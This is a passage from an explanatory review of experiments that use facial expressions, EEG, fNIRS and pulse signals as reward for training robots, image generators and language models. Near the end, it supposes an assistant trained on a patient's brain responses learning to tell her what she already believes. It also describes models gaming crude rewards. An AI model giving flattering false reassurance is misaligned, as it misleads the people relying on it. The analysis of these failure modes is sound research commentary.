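The 17 participants were mostly computer science students. To make them care about the taxi, the researchers gave each of them $12 in poker chips, charged them $4 to lease a taxi for each of three rounds, and added or took away chips according to its score. The researchers also let participants choose their vehicle, without telling them that the choice affected only its appearance. The taxi switched at random between chasing passengers, roadblocks and parked cars, which gave participants plenty to react to.

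Before training the decoder, six of the researchers tried the task themselves. Each watched one round from every participant, with the participant's face next to a replay of the game in which coloured blocks hid what the objects were. They then guessed the order of the three rewards. To score a guess, they used Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

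A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one scores −1, and random guesses average 0. Three objects make three pairs, so swapping two neighbours in a perfect ranking leaves two pairs in the right order and one in the wrong order, which gives (2 − 1)/3, or 1/3.

The six researchers averaged 0.209, which means they got about 60% of the pairs right, compared with 50% for guessing. The best averaged 0.569, or 78% of pairs, and was the only one to beat guessing by a statistically significant margin after correction for six tests. One did worse than guessing. The faces evidently contained some information about the rewards, but most of the researchers couldn't extract much of it, even with the replay.

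The decoder did better than random ranking on rounds held back from training (p = 0.0024), and still did so, though less clearly, without the marked gestures (p = 0.0207). These rounds came from the same 17 people, so the decoder had already learned from each of their faces. It mostly failed on the participants whom the researchers had also found hard to read, which suggests that some people show little on their faces while they watch. Reactions to a loss of 1 and a loss of 5 also looked much alike. If that is generally true, engineers may be able to learn from a face whether an event was good or bad but not how bad it was, and a system that added up such rewards would give minor and serious harms similar weight.

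The researchers then ran a live test with ten friends, who took part at home because of the pandemic. They were new to the study, weren't paid and hadn't practised driving the taxi. Each friend watched one round while the taxi used their facial reactions to update its estimate of the reward order. The taxi finished with a positive score in nine of the ten rounds. In seven, it ended up favouring reward orders that put passengers first, which led to the best behaviour; a random choice would do so a third of the time. This is encouraging, since the friends had no money at stake, but the test was small and informal, with only six possible reward orders.

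Fourteen of the original participants also watched a robot arm sort objects for recycling. They earned $2 for each can it put in the bin and lost $1 for anything else. The researchers reused the taxi decoder but kept only its estimate of whether a reaction was positive. They averaged that estimate over each run, which lasted less than 20 seconds, and then over all the viewers. The resulting ranking of eight runs agreed fairly well with the true ranking (τ = 0.70, p = 0.034).

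Averaging over a whole run avoids the credit assignment problem, because the system no longer has to work out which movement people liked. The score can rank complete attempts, much as a labeller ranks complete replies, but the robot can't learn from it where an attempt went wrong. Cui and colleagues tested the decoder on a new task in the recycling test and on new faces in the live test, but not on both at once.

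### When people know they are teaching

Expressions that people perform for a system may be easier to decode than spontaneous ones. Li and colleagues measured this effect at a science museum in Amsterdam, where 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 each spent up to 15 minutes training a character in a version of *Super Mario Bros*. The researchers kept the data from 498 of them. Everyone pressed one key for approval and another for disapproval. The researchers told two of the four groups that their facial expressions would also count, although only the key presses did. Two groups also saw a leaderboard with the scores of relatives or friends training in the same room.

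The team later trained a network to predict, from two seconds of video around each key press, which key the person had pressed. They tested it only on people who were not in its training data. Random guesses were right about half the time.

| Told that faces would count? | Leaderboard? | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 66% |
| Yes | No | 70% |
| No | Yes | 73% |
| Yes | Yes | 78% |

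Telling people that their faces counted added 4 or 5 percentage points. The leaderboard added 7 or 8, even though it didn't require people to do anything with their faces. How much people care about the result may therefore matter at least as much as whether they are performing for the camera. The 66% in the first row is the closest of the four figures to what could be learned from unprompted faces, but even those visitors were deliberately judging the character.

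To compare faces with key presses as feedback, Li and colleagues retrained the character on the recorded sessions, replacing each press with the network's prediction from the face. In the first three groups, this worked only a little better than random feedback. In the group with 78% accuracy, the character scored around 10 points with the predictions and around 20 with the actual presses, reduced to positive or negative. Both scores are low for a game in which finishing a level earns 100 points.

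The presses worked better when the researchers kept TAMER's weights, which let the character recover from a slump partway through training. The slump came when trainers stopped rewarding simple progress and began to teach tricks that earned no points, such as picking up mushrooms. The game score therefore partly measured something the trainers no longer wanted. Even so, the recovery suggests that a decoder would be more useful if it estimated how strongly a person approved.

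This comparison favours facial reactions because the network judged only the moments when someone had pressed a key, so people had already picked out the moments that mattered. But it may also put them at a disadvantage, because people were reacting to a character that was learning from their key presses, not their expressions. Facial reactions could also be useful later in training, since people pressed the keys far less often after the early stages.

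*Teaching Drones on the Fly* (Pollak, Salfinger and Hummel, 2022) used deliberate facial expressions as the only reward. Sixteen volunteers clicked on a command and watched a video of a drone flying to a hammer, a book or a bottle. They then had five seconds to show the camera what they thought of its choice. Existing software estimated the probability of each of seven expressions, and the researchers converted these into a reward with fixed weights: +3 for happy, +1 for surprised, 0 for neutral, −2 for disgusted or afraid, and −3 for angry or sad. For example, a face rated 60% likely to be happy, 30% neutral and 10% sad gives 0.6 × 3 − 0.1 × 3, or 1.5. For each command, the simulated drone chose the action with the highest average reward so far.

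The drone learned all three commands correctly in 57% of the 21 sessions, compared with about 4% expected from guessing. The task removes the credit assignment problem, because each expression follows a single action and has its own time slot. But many expressions that volunteers meant as negative still produced a positive reward. The rewards from positive and negative expressions were clearly separate for some volunteers but hard to tell apart for one.

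### Accuracy on unseen people

A decoder in a product with many users would have to work on faces it wasn't trained on. Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025), in *Why the face?*, tested this with 25 people who watched 30 short videos. Ten showed a robot failing, ten showed a person failing, and ten showed no failure. A webcam filmed the viewers from the front, and two infrared cameras on a neckband filmed them from below the chin. The researchers then trained models on these recordings to detect when a viewer was reacting to a failure.

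On people outside the training data, the best model using the neckband was right 65.8% of the time, and the best model using facial measurements from the webcam was right 60.6% of the time. A model that always answered "no failure" would have been right about 58% of the time. If failures and non-failures count equally, the two models got 67% and 63% right, compared with 50% for guessing, so they had learned only a little about how people react in general.

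Personal models did far better. Trained on 5% of one person's data and tested on the rest, they reached 84.7% accuracy with the neckband and 78.8% with the webcam. However, the researchers chose the 5% at random from a single viewing session, so the models had probably learned from moments very close to the ones in the test. Training on one day and testing on another would be harder and more realistic. *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (2025) also reports success within individuals, but its experiments did not include entirely new people.

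If each user needs a personal decoder, each user also has to supply labelled examples. The woman from the clinic might have to rate several replies before the app could learn anything from her face, so the implicit method would still need explicit ratings at the start.

Even a decoder that works well detects only what people perceive as an error. Some customers thought the coffee robot was making a mistake when it gripped the cups tightly, though its designers had intended this. *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (2025) treats people's perceptions as the target. Its experiments put a face-based error detector into a working robot and included a staged error that some participants might not consider an error, to find out whether the detector would follow each person's view. Targeting perceptions makes sense when the user is the best judge of the task, as with packing a box to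 their own instructions, but less sense when the user can be wrong about what happened, as with a medical answer.

### What does a smile mean?

The main objection to facial rewards is that smiles are ambiguous, and the robot studies support this objection. Smiles made up a large share of the gestures in the taxi recordings, but Cui and colleagues found that they didn't correlate strongly with either good or bad events. People at the coffee robot smiled during 60% of the errors and, outside errors, in 62% of the interactions. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because interactions lasted more than five minutes, which gave people more time to smile. Still, a system that treated smiles as praise would have rewarded many of the errors. Several earlier systems did treat smiles as praise, including one that steered an agent towards behaviour likely to make people smile.

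Grimaces were more informative. Stiber and colleagues saw them during 21% of errors and never at other times. But a system that relied on grimaces alone would have missed about four errors in five.

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviews the evidence for the common assumption that facial movements reveal how people feel. It says that nobody can confidently infer happiness from a smile, anger from a scowl or sadness from a frown (quoted in Association for Psychological Science, *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*). Lisa Feldman Barrett, the lead author, said that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry (The Times, *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions*, 2019).

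How much a scowl reveals also depends on how often people scowl for other reasons. Suppose someone is angry in 100 of 1,000 moments, and scowls in 25% of the angry moments and 5% of the others. That makes 25 angry scowls and 45 scowls of concentration, confusion or something else. Seeing a scowl then raises the probability that the person is angry from 10% to about 36%, but most of the scowls still don't come from anger.

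This helps to explain a later dispute. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) combined studies of six emotions and found an average effect size of only 0.13 for how often an emotion occurs with the full facial expression that theory predicts. A reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), interprets their analyses as evidence of a substantial association, up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology. An association can be strong by that standard and still too weak to show what one person feels at one moment. Engineers may find it strong enough if they can combine many reactions to the same kind of event, as the taxi did, but not if they have only one reaction to a reply that nobody else will read.

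Defenders of facial rewards can answer that a decoder doesn't need to name an emotion. Cui and colleagues trained theirs to connect patterns of movement with money gained or lost. If people tend to smile and shake their heads after a crash, the network can learn that this combination signals a loss. The objection applies much more strongly to the drone study, because its fixed weights assume that a happy-looking face means approval.

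Training a decoder on outcomes is a good answer to the problem of naming emotions, but it still requires similar reactions to follow similar outcomes when the person, the task or the people around them change. There is evidence against that even for posed expressions. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 categories of emotion, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate consistency. People who rated the photographs also judged the same face differently when they knew the scenario.

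Engineers could therefore also give the decoder context. Stiber and colleagues suggest using gaze and scene analysis to work out what a person is reacting to, and giving more weight to reactions that several people share. This would probably reduce mistakes in interpreting smiles. But the decoder trained on the taxi task could be reused for recycling because it had learned nothing about taxis, and a decoder that relies on the details of one setting may be harder to use in another.

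## Brain signals as reward

The error-related potential is a brief EEG response to a perceived error. People don't control it, whereas they can pose a smile. *Error-related potentials* (Pires, Castelo-Branco and colleagues, 2022) describes four situations that produce one: noticing your own mistake, learning from feedback that an earlier choice was wrong, watching another person or a machine make a mistake, and getting an unexpected result from a device you control with brain signals. Watching a machine is the most convenient of these for training a robot, because the person only has to watch.

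The response is small compared with the brain's other electrical activity, so psychologists usually average many recordings to see it. But a reward needs an estimate after each event. *Errare machinale est* (Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán, 2014) reviewed more than a decade of work and found consistent evidence that decoders can detect the response to a single event.

The brain responds to an error within a fraction of a second, whereas facial reactions to the simulated taxi could begin seconds before or after an event. Brain signals therefore make credit assignment easier, as long as the error happens at a clear moment, such as when a robot picks up the wrong object. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) points out that the response still comes only after the error. It can therefore help a robot avoid the next collision, but not the one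 that triggered the response.

### From an error response to a reward

The decoder takes a short stretch of EEG after each action and estimates the probability p that the person perceived an error. The simplest way to use this is to subtract it from whatever reward the task already provides:

total reward = task reward − w × p

The weight w sets how much the brain signal counts. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* uses a centred version:

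total reward = task reward + w × (0.5 − p)

With a weight of 0.3, an action's reward falls by 0.12 if the decoder gives it an error probability of 0.9, and rises by 0.09 if the probability is 0.2. At 0.5, where the decoder's uncertainty is greatest, the reward doesn't change.

The two formulas differ only by a constant, 0.5w per step. The constant doesn't affect which policy is best if every attempt lasts equally long, but it matters if an attempt ends as soon as the robot succeeds. Under the centred formula, a robot that never seems to make errors then gets a little more reward for every step it delays. The choice of zero point caused the same problem when feelings were summed.

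### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that 10% of a robot's actions are errors, and that the decoder is right 75% of the time, on errors and correct actions alike. In 1,000 actions, it gives these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Correct actions | 225 | 675 | 900 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Only 75 of the 300 alarms (25%) follow an actual error. The decoder is three times as likely to raise an alarm after an error as after a correct action, but correct actions are nine times as common.

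A robot that stopped at every alarm would therefore stop unnecessarily three times out of four. False alarms do less harm in learning, which averages over many events. If each alarm subtracts w from the reward, the average penalty is 0.75w for an error and 0.25w for a correct action, so the correct action still scores higher. Repetition also makes the alarms more informative. If the same action sets off an alarm three separate times, the probability that it is an error rises from 10% to 25%, then 50%, then 75%.

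As with the taxi, this works only if the decoder's mistakes are independent. If the viewer's brain responds to every fast movement, even harmless ones, repetition will teach the robot to move slowly. A robot arm also rarely makes exactly the same movement twice, so the policy has to generalise across similar movements.

The share of alarms that are true falls as the robot improves, to about 3% when only 1% of its actions are errors. Accuracy figures from balanced experiments, in which half the events are errors, can therefore be misleading. In such an experiment, 75% of this decoder's alarms would be true. If the decoder kept reporting a 75% chance of error after every alarm when the true figure was 25%, the centred formula would penalise many actions that were probably fine.

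### The robot-arm experiments

Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, tested this kind of reward on a simulated robot arm. The arm had to pick up a red can and put it on a marked spot without hitting a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle or some bread. The researchers compared three rewards:

- The *sparse* reward paid the arm for completing the task and penalised collisions.
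- The *dense* reward added payments for staying close to an ideal path, which the engineers had to specify.
- The *neural* reward combined the task's own signals with the decoder's output, so the arm earned more when the estimated probability of an error was low.

They trained each policy for 150,000 steps, with five runs for each condition and participant. The table gives results for the middle and last thirds of training. Path efficiency compares the length of the ideal route with the length of the route the arm took, so a higher value means a more direct route.

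| Reward | Success, middle third | Success, last third | Path efficiency, last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 1% | 0% | 0.60 |
| Neural | 17% | 39% | 0.59 |
| Dense | 25% | 54% | 0.74 |

Kim and colleagues call the neural and dense rewards comparable. The neural reward achieved most of the dense reward's improvement in success rate but still fell 15 percentage points short, and results varied widely within each condition (standard deviations of 39 and 45 points). Its routes were also no more direct than the sparse reward's. The researchers say this is expected, because people prefer an arm that keeps its distance from objects even if the route is longer.

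However, the EEG came from an existing public dataset in which 12 people had watched a real robot act against their expectations, and nobody watched the simulated arm. Kim and colleagues trained a decoder on recordings from 11 people at a time and tested it on the twelfth, where it was usually 70% to 90% accurate. They then replayed the recordings while the simulated arm trained.

The paper doesn't explain how the program matched a recording to each movement of the arm, so it's unclear what the experiment showed. If the program simply played the recordings in order, the neural reward had no connection to what the arm was doing. If it played an error recording whenever the arm broke some rule, the information about good and bad movements came from the rule, and the EEG added realistic noise. That would still be useful, because it would show that a reward as noisy as decoded EEG can train a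 policy. But either way, the arm didn't learn a person's preferences from that person's reactions to its movements.

*Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, a master's thesis by the same first author, reports the same experiment and results, so it isn't a replication. The follow-up, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, is a new experiment with a similar arm and longer training, but it uses the same dataset. It describes the recordings as both streamed in sequence and aligned in time, so it's unclear how they were matched to actions.

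The follow-up tested the weight more thoroughly:

| Weight of the neural reward | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (sparse reward only) | 22% | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.86 |

A moderate weight on the neural reward helped, but a weight of 0.5 did worse than no neural reward. The researchers suggest that a high weight amplifies the decoder's noise and makes the arm too cautious, which would explain why the arm had the fewest collisions at 0.5. This is plausible, but the collision counts varied so much between runs (standard deviations of 9 to 16) that the differences between weights are weak evidence for it.

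The earlier study found the opposite pattern, with the highest of its three weights (0.1, 0.4 and 0.7) working best. One possible reason is that the arm in that study learned nothing from the sparse reward alone, so a strong extra signal had little to disrupt, whereas the arm in the later study could learn some of the task without the extra signal. The two studies also used different formulas for the neural reward. Engineers therefore can't assume that the best weight for one task will work for another.

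In *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2017) recorded EEG from seven people during a simulated task and used their brain responses to a robot's errors as the robot's live reward signal. The robot learned to recognise people's gestures and, at the same time, which action each gesture called for. The decoder that detected the error responses had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on errors and on correct actions) of 91%, compared with 50% for guessing. If it were 91% accurate on both and 10% of actions were errors, about 53% of the errors it reported would be real. The researchers then tested the method on a real robot.

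This is stronger evidence that a person's brain responses can teach a robot, although the moment of error is clearer to a viewer when a robot chooses the wrong action for a gesture than when it steers an arm badly around a cereal box. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, a review of 13 papers on the subject, found that all the work had taken place in laboratories.

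### Slower signals from blood flow

*Functional near-infrared spectroscopy*, or fNIRS, tracks changes in blood oxygenation near the surface of the brain. A headband shines infrared light through the forehead and measures how much comes back, which depends on how much oxygen the blood is carrying. fNIRS locates brain activity better than EEG and tolerates more movement. But blood flow changes slowly, so the signal lags events by about five to seven seconds. A robot that makes two moves a second would make 10 to 14 moves in that time, and a decoder would have to work out which one the person was responding to.

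Researchers at Tufts University are developing a system called NEURO-LOOP that would use fNIRS as feedback. Their first report, *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues, 2025), describes a study of 25 people aged 19 to 27. Each did three or four tasks lasting two to five minutes, drawn from three settings (a robot arm moving a block, a spacecraft landing and the game Flappy Bird). Participants controlled the agent themselves in some tasks and in others watched a program that played well until it began to choose bad actions. The researchers used a decoder to estimate from the brain signal how well the agent was doing.

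The researchers labeled the brain signals by the quality of the agent's actions, which they calculated by comparing them with the actions of ten good policies. They didn't ask participants what they thought of each action, so the signal recorded during a bad landing was labeled "bad" even if the participant didn't notice the landing or didn't care about it.

The first report gave average scores of about 77% for telling good performance from bad and 72% for telling apart three levels. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025) then reported averages of 67% for good versus bad and 46% for three levels, where guessing would score 50% and 33%. The second paper discarded surplus examples so that each class had the same number, which may explain part of the drop.

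These are F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are true (a) with the share of errors that the decoder catches (b). The formula is F1 = 2ab / (a + b). In the earlier example, 25% of alarms were true and the decoder caught 75% of errors, so F1 would be about 38%, although the decoder was right 75% of the time.

Transfer to new people was poor. The best case was watching the robot arm:

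| Decoder tested on | Two levels (F1) | Three levels (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| People in its training data | 72% | 50% |
| New people | 54% | 33% |
| New people, after calibration | 57% | 41% |
| Guessing | 50% | 33% |

Across all six combinations of setting and task, the scores for new people averaged 49% and 29%, no better than guessing. Calibration with 20% of the new person's own data raised these averages by about 6 and 12 percentage points, to 55% and 41%. The increases of 17% and 41% that Santaniello and colleagues report are relative.

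The researchers also trained models to estimate how far each action was from a good one. For people in the training data, these models explained 77% of the variation when participants watched and 81% when they took control. In the spacecraft task with participants in control, the models explained 1% of the variation for new people, possibly because individual brains differ so much, and 23% after calibration with 30% of those people's data.

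Overlap in the data may also have contributed. The researchers cut the recordings into windows of about five to seven seconds that started every one or two seconds, so neighbouring windows shared most of their data. If neighbours were split between the training and test data, the test was too easy. Participants also described watching the spacecraft and Flappy Bird as boring, and a bored viewer may produce a weaker signal.

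In *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) used the dataset to train a simulated robot to pick up a cube and place it on a target. They took data from 21 people who had watched or controlled a robot doing a similar task. Each stored action came with the brain signal recorded at the time, so the link between behaviour and signal was clearer than in the robot-arm experiments. But the policy was trained on these recordings later, so the participants weren't responding to what it did.

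The researchers tried the decoder's output at three points in the learning algorithm:

- They changed the *reward* for the stored action. This did little or nothing.
- They changed the action's *priority*, which determines how often the algorithm reuses it for learning. This helped modestly in most cases.
- They changed its *Q-value*, the total future reward that the algorithm expects from taking the action. This consistently improved learning over a baseline that used the same stored actions without the brain signal.

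The researchers think that changing the Q-value worked best because it influences the policy most directly. The benefit was largest when they introduced the recordings at the start of training, smaller when the robot already succeeded 20% of the time, and absent when they introduced them later. This limits the possible saving, since the signal helped the robot start learning but didn't improve a policy that already worked reasonably well.

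The weak result for reward disagrees with one of the robot-arm studies. Adding neural feedback to the reward raised success from 0% to 39% in that study, but barely improved on the baseline in the experiment by Santaniello and colleagues. They nevertheless call their result consistent with the robot-arm study's finding that neural feedback performed about as well as a dense reward. The two experiments used different algorithms and baselines, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

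The 2026 experiment included a control that the robot-arm papers lack. As the researchers added noise to the decoder's output, the gains from changing Q-values shrank towards the baseline. This is good evidence that the gains depended on the information in the output and didn't come merely from adding extra numbers to the algorithm.

But the information was about the quality of the robot's actions, measured against good existing policies. The researchers acknowledge that labels based on these policies may not match what participants thought. They also trained the decoders on data from all available participants, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would work with a new person. They have yet to compare it with simpler feedback, such as a button press.

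### Reading and looking at images

It is harder to tell what caused a brain signal when someone is reading a paragraph than when they are watching a robot make a mistake. The mistake happens at a specific time, but a reader may react to a word, a sentence or the whole paragraph. In *Cognitive Feedback*, Harada and Oseki (2025) avoided part of this problem by using an existing dataset of EEG and eye movements from 12 people reading about 400 sentences from film reviews. The eye tracker showed which word each person was looking at, so the EEG could be matched to individual words.

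Cognitive Preference Optimization has three steps. First, a decoder learns to score sentences from their text and a reader's EEG, using pairs in which one sentence has been marked as better. The decoder then scores new pairs, which requires a reader's EEG but no further ratings. Finally, a language model trains on the decoder's choices with direct preference optimisation, as it would on human choices.

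The "better" sentence in each pair was the more positive one, according to the labels in the source collection. The decoder picked it out with the following accuracy, where guessing would give 50%:

| Input to the decoder | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 79.3% | 79.1% |
| Text and EEG | 82.9% | 81.6% |
| Text and random noise | 75.4% | 77.4% |

Adding EEG improved the two language models' results by 3.6 and 2.5 percentage points over text alone. The noise control makes it less likely that the gain came simply from giving the decoder more inputs. However, text accounts for most of the improvement over guessing, and the comparison has no decoder that used EEG alone. Readers were also asked to judge whether each sentence was positive or negative, so the EEG may reflect that they recognised a positive review, whether or not they enjoyed reading it.

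Harada and Oseki then trained a small language model, GPT-2-large, to write positive film reviews. They trained a separate model on each type of feedback, using the same 506 pairs, built from only 47 sentences. The labels came from human ratings, the text-only decoder or the decoder with EEG. GPT-4o judged which model's reviews were more positive. The model trained with EEG did about as well as the others or slightly better.

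This shows that labels made partly from EEG can replace human ratings in a very simple task, but not that the EEG was needed, because the text-only labels worked about as well. With more training pairs, the model became more positive. Given the opening of a complaint about a film's length, it responded enthusiastically and then praised the cast. The labels rewarded positive text, so the model had learned to produce it whether or not it made sense as a continuation.

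*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring what people liked. Ten people each saw 130 AI-generated images with the instructions used to make them, and pressed a button for "satisfied" or "unsatisfied". They then rated each image again, and the researchers discarded trials with inconsistent answers. The best decoder predicted the answer from the EEG with 80.7% accuracy on balanced classes, compared with about 50% for guessing.

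The decoder used EEG from 2.3 to 0.3 seconds before the button press, to exclude most of the activity involved in moving a finger. Accuracy was highest from 2 to 1 seconds before the press, and removing the electrodes over the front of the head reduced it to 75.9%. These results support the researchers' view that they were decoding an evaluation rather than a movement. But the participants knew they had to give a verdict, so the signal may depend on deliberate judgment and might not appear when someone glances at an image with no question to answer.

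Removing trials with inconsistent answers also made decoding easier. In ordinary use, people are often unsure whether they like something, and those cases would remain.

Zhang and colleagues used the decoder to control an image generator. If the decoder predicted that the viewer was dissatisfied, another model criticised the image and rewrote the instructions, and the generator tried again. The loop stopped when the decoder predicted satisfaction or the system reached a limit. The share of images that users found satisfactory rose for all seven generators, for example from 65% to 92% with GPT-4o's image generator and from 3% to 28% with Stable Diffusion XL.

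The baseline for these figures was the first image, so later images benefited from extra attempts and rewritten instructions. If a user likes a random 40% of images, extra attempts alone give a 92% chance that they will like at least one of five. Zhang and colleagues argue that ratings rose steadily over the iterations, which random restarts wouldn't produce. But the model that rewrote the instructions could have caused the rise. The EEG gave it only a signal to continue, with no information about what was wrong with the image. A fair test would include another group that got the same number of rewrites without EEG, or that could reject images with a button.

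The interface also left the models' weights unchanged and used the brain signal only to decide whether to make another image. Zhang and colleagues intend it for people who can't speak or press buttons, and it may still be valuable to them. But the ten participants were healthy, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would work for that group. As the images improved, a larger share of the "dissatisfied" signals would also be false. If a user liked 90% of the images and the decoder was right 80% of the time for both liked and disliked images, only about 31% of those signals would be correct.

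### Surprise, dislike and moral disapproval

Even with a perfect decoder, we would still not know what the brain was responding to. A person may be *surprised* because an event differs from what they expected, whether better or worse. They may *dislike* it because it is worse than they wanted. Or they may feel *moral disapproval* because they think somebody has done wrong, even if they expected it and it didn't affect them.

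*Feedback-Related Negativity and Frontal Midline Theta Reflect Dissociable Processing of Reinforcement* makes the difference between surprise and value precise. A *signed* prediction error is how much better or worse an outcome is than expected, while an *unsigned* one is only the size of the difference. If a person expects $5 and gets $10, the signed error is +5, and if they get nothing, it is −5. The unsigned error is 5 in both cases. Engineers who want a reward need something like the signed error, because subtracting the unsigned one would penalise a pleasant surprise as much as a disappointment.

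Neuroscientists disagree about what the brain's error responses reflect. Much of the evidence concerns the *feedback-related negativity*, a dip in the EEG after a person learns the outcome of a choice. One theory links the dip to outcomes worse than expected, while another links activity in the same part of the brain to any unexpected outcome, good or bad (Gu, Hu and colleagues, 2016, *Neural Activities Underlying the Feedback Express Salience Prediction Errors*).

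*The feedback-related negativity reflects “more or less” prediction error* reports an experiment in which the dip was larger when people avoided a loss than when they suffered one. A system that treated a large dip as disapproval would have wrongly ranked suffering the loss as the better outcome. The dip was also larger for rarer outcomes. But *Emotional State and Feedback-Related Negativity Induced by Positive, Negative, and Combined Reinforcement* reports a larger dip after the word "wrong" than after "correct", and a separate increase when the feedback was unexpected. Surprise and value probably both contribute, in proportions that depend on the task.

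The robot experiments can't separate dislike from surprise, because the robot's errors also violated people's expectations. *A deep neural network and transfer learning combined method for cross-task classification* defines error-related potentials as responses to "perceived wrongdoing or unexpected events". *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* mentions an experiment in which people evaluated a robot arm by their own subjective criteria, which is closer to measuring dislike. But a movement that fails to meet someone's criteria may also surprise them.

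The experiments differ in what their decoders learned to predict:

| Experiment | What the decoder learned to predict | What the signal could reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot arm | Whether a robot had made an error | Surprise, dislike or both |
| NEURO-LOOP | How good an agent's actions were | Surprise, dislike, attention or effort |
| Film reviews | Which sentence was more positive | Recognition of the sentiment, or a feeling about it |
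| Image interface | Whether the viewer said they were satisfied | Satisfaction, or surprise at a mismatch with the instructions |

Zhang and colleagues come closest to isolating dislike, because they used the viewers' own judgments as labels. But an image with the wrong number of ice cubes is both unsatisfactory and unexpected. To separate dislike from surprise, researchers would need images that people expected to be bad and images that were unexpectedly good.

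None of these experiments isolates moral disapproval. Their materials were robot movements, games, film reviews and images, and none of the decoders was trained on people's judgments of right and wrong. A suitable test would vary wrongdoing and surprise separately. For example, participants could watch a robot skilfully steal a patient's wallet, as they had been told it would, and then another robot accidentally drop a spoon. A decoder of moral disapproval should respond to the theft but not to the dropped spoon, while a decoder of surprise should respond only to the dropped spoon.

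The distinction would matter a great deal in training an assistant on such signals. If the woman from the clinic wore an EEG cap and expected to hear that her scan was routine, an accurate warning would surprise her and could look like an error. False reassurance would match her expectations and might produce no response. An assistant trained to avoid error responses could therefore learn to tell her what she already believed. Because the brain responds less to outcomes it expects, a fault that the assistant repeated often enough might also gradually stop drawing a penalty.

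## Models that predict human reactions and turn them into reward

Training an agent on live faces or brain signals is slow, because someone has to sit in front of a sensor for every action that earns a reward. Engineers can instead record people's reactions once and train a model to predict them from what the people were looking at or reading. The model then predicts reactions to the agent's own camera images or replies, and these predictions become the reward. Training can run for as long as the engineers like without anyone present.

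A predictor can also score several possible actions before the agent takes any of them, whereas an EEG error response comes only after the error. But the predictor has to be accurate even for situations that nobody has reacted to.

### Learning to drive from pulse signals

In an early example, *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2018) asked four experienced drivers to find their way out of a simulated maze and recorded each driver's pulse for about 20 minutes with a sensor on one finger. They measured the height of the pulse wave, not the heart rate. When people are startled or afraid, the body diverts blood from the skin to the muscles and vital organs, so each heartbeat makes a smaller wave at the fingertip. In one recording, the wave began to shrink before the driver hit a wall.

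McDuff and Kapoor rescaled each driver's wave heights from 0 (most stressed) to 1 (calmest) and trained a neural network to predict the height from the view in front of the car. Its typical error on later footage from the same drive was between 0.10 and 0.19, depending on the driver. On average, this was 0.21 lower than the error from random guessing, which is a weak standard because a model that always predicted the average height would usually beat it too.

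They then trained a simulated car by reinforcement learning, with a reward that mixed the task with the prediction:

total reward = λ × task reward + (1 − λ) × predicted pulse height

The weight λ runs from 0 (only the pulse counts) to 1 (only the task counts). Suppose a fast turn has a task reward of 0.8 and a predicted pulse height of 0.3, while a slow turn has 0.5 and 0.6. At λ = 0.25, the slow turn scores higher, with a total of 0.575 against 0.425 for the fast turn. At λ = 0.75, the fast turn scores higher, with 0.675 against 0.525.

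The researchers tried three tasks: keeping up speed, getting far from the start, and reaching a goal. A crash gave a task reward of −10 and ended the attempt. Over ten runs of each setting, cars trained on a suitable mixture learned all three tasks faster than cars trained on the task reward alone. Intermediate weights such as 0.25 worked best. Lower values of λ made the cars cautious sooner, but with too little weight on the task, they stayed safe by hardly moving.

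McDuff and Kapoor judged safety by how long each attempt lasted, since only a crash cut it short, and did not report separate crash counts. But the predicted pulse height is never negative, so a car earns reward for every moment it keeps driving. Any reward with that property would encourage long attempts. The researchers partly dealt with this by training another car with a reward based on its distance from the wall, which also ran from 0 to 1. On the speed task, the car with the pulse reward earned more and lasted longer. The network had therefore probably learned more than how close the walls were, though the comparison used only one distance formula and one task.

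The pulse reward was most useful early on. In another test, λ was 1 − 1/N in the Nth attempt, so the pulse reward supplied the whole reward in the first attempt, half in the second and a tenth in the tenth. These cars survived much longer than cars with a fixed λ of 0.25, apparently because they had learned not to crash before the task reward took over.

All the main results used the model of a single driver, which had the largest prediction error of all the drivers' models. McDuff and Kapoor say the other models gave similar results. The method evidently doesn't need a very accurate predictor, at least in a maze where most stressful views contain a wall.

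### Excitement, fear and smiles

McDuff and Kapoor describe their signal as an indicator of high arousal, so, like a fast pulse, it can mean either excitement or fear. A driver who loves speed and a driver who dreads the next corner could produce the same small wave, and the reward would penalise the car in both cases. This does little harm in a maze, where the exciting moments are mostly dangerous. It would matter more for the woman from the clinic, because if the assistant told her that the second scan was clear, her heart might well race, and a reward for calm would penalise the assistant.

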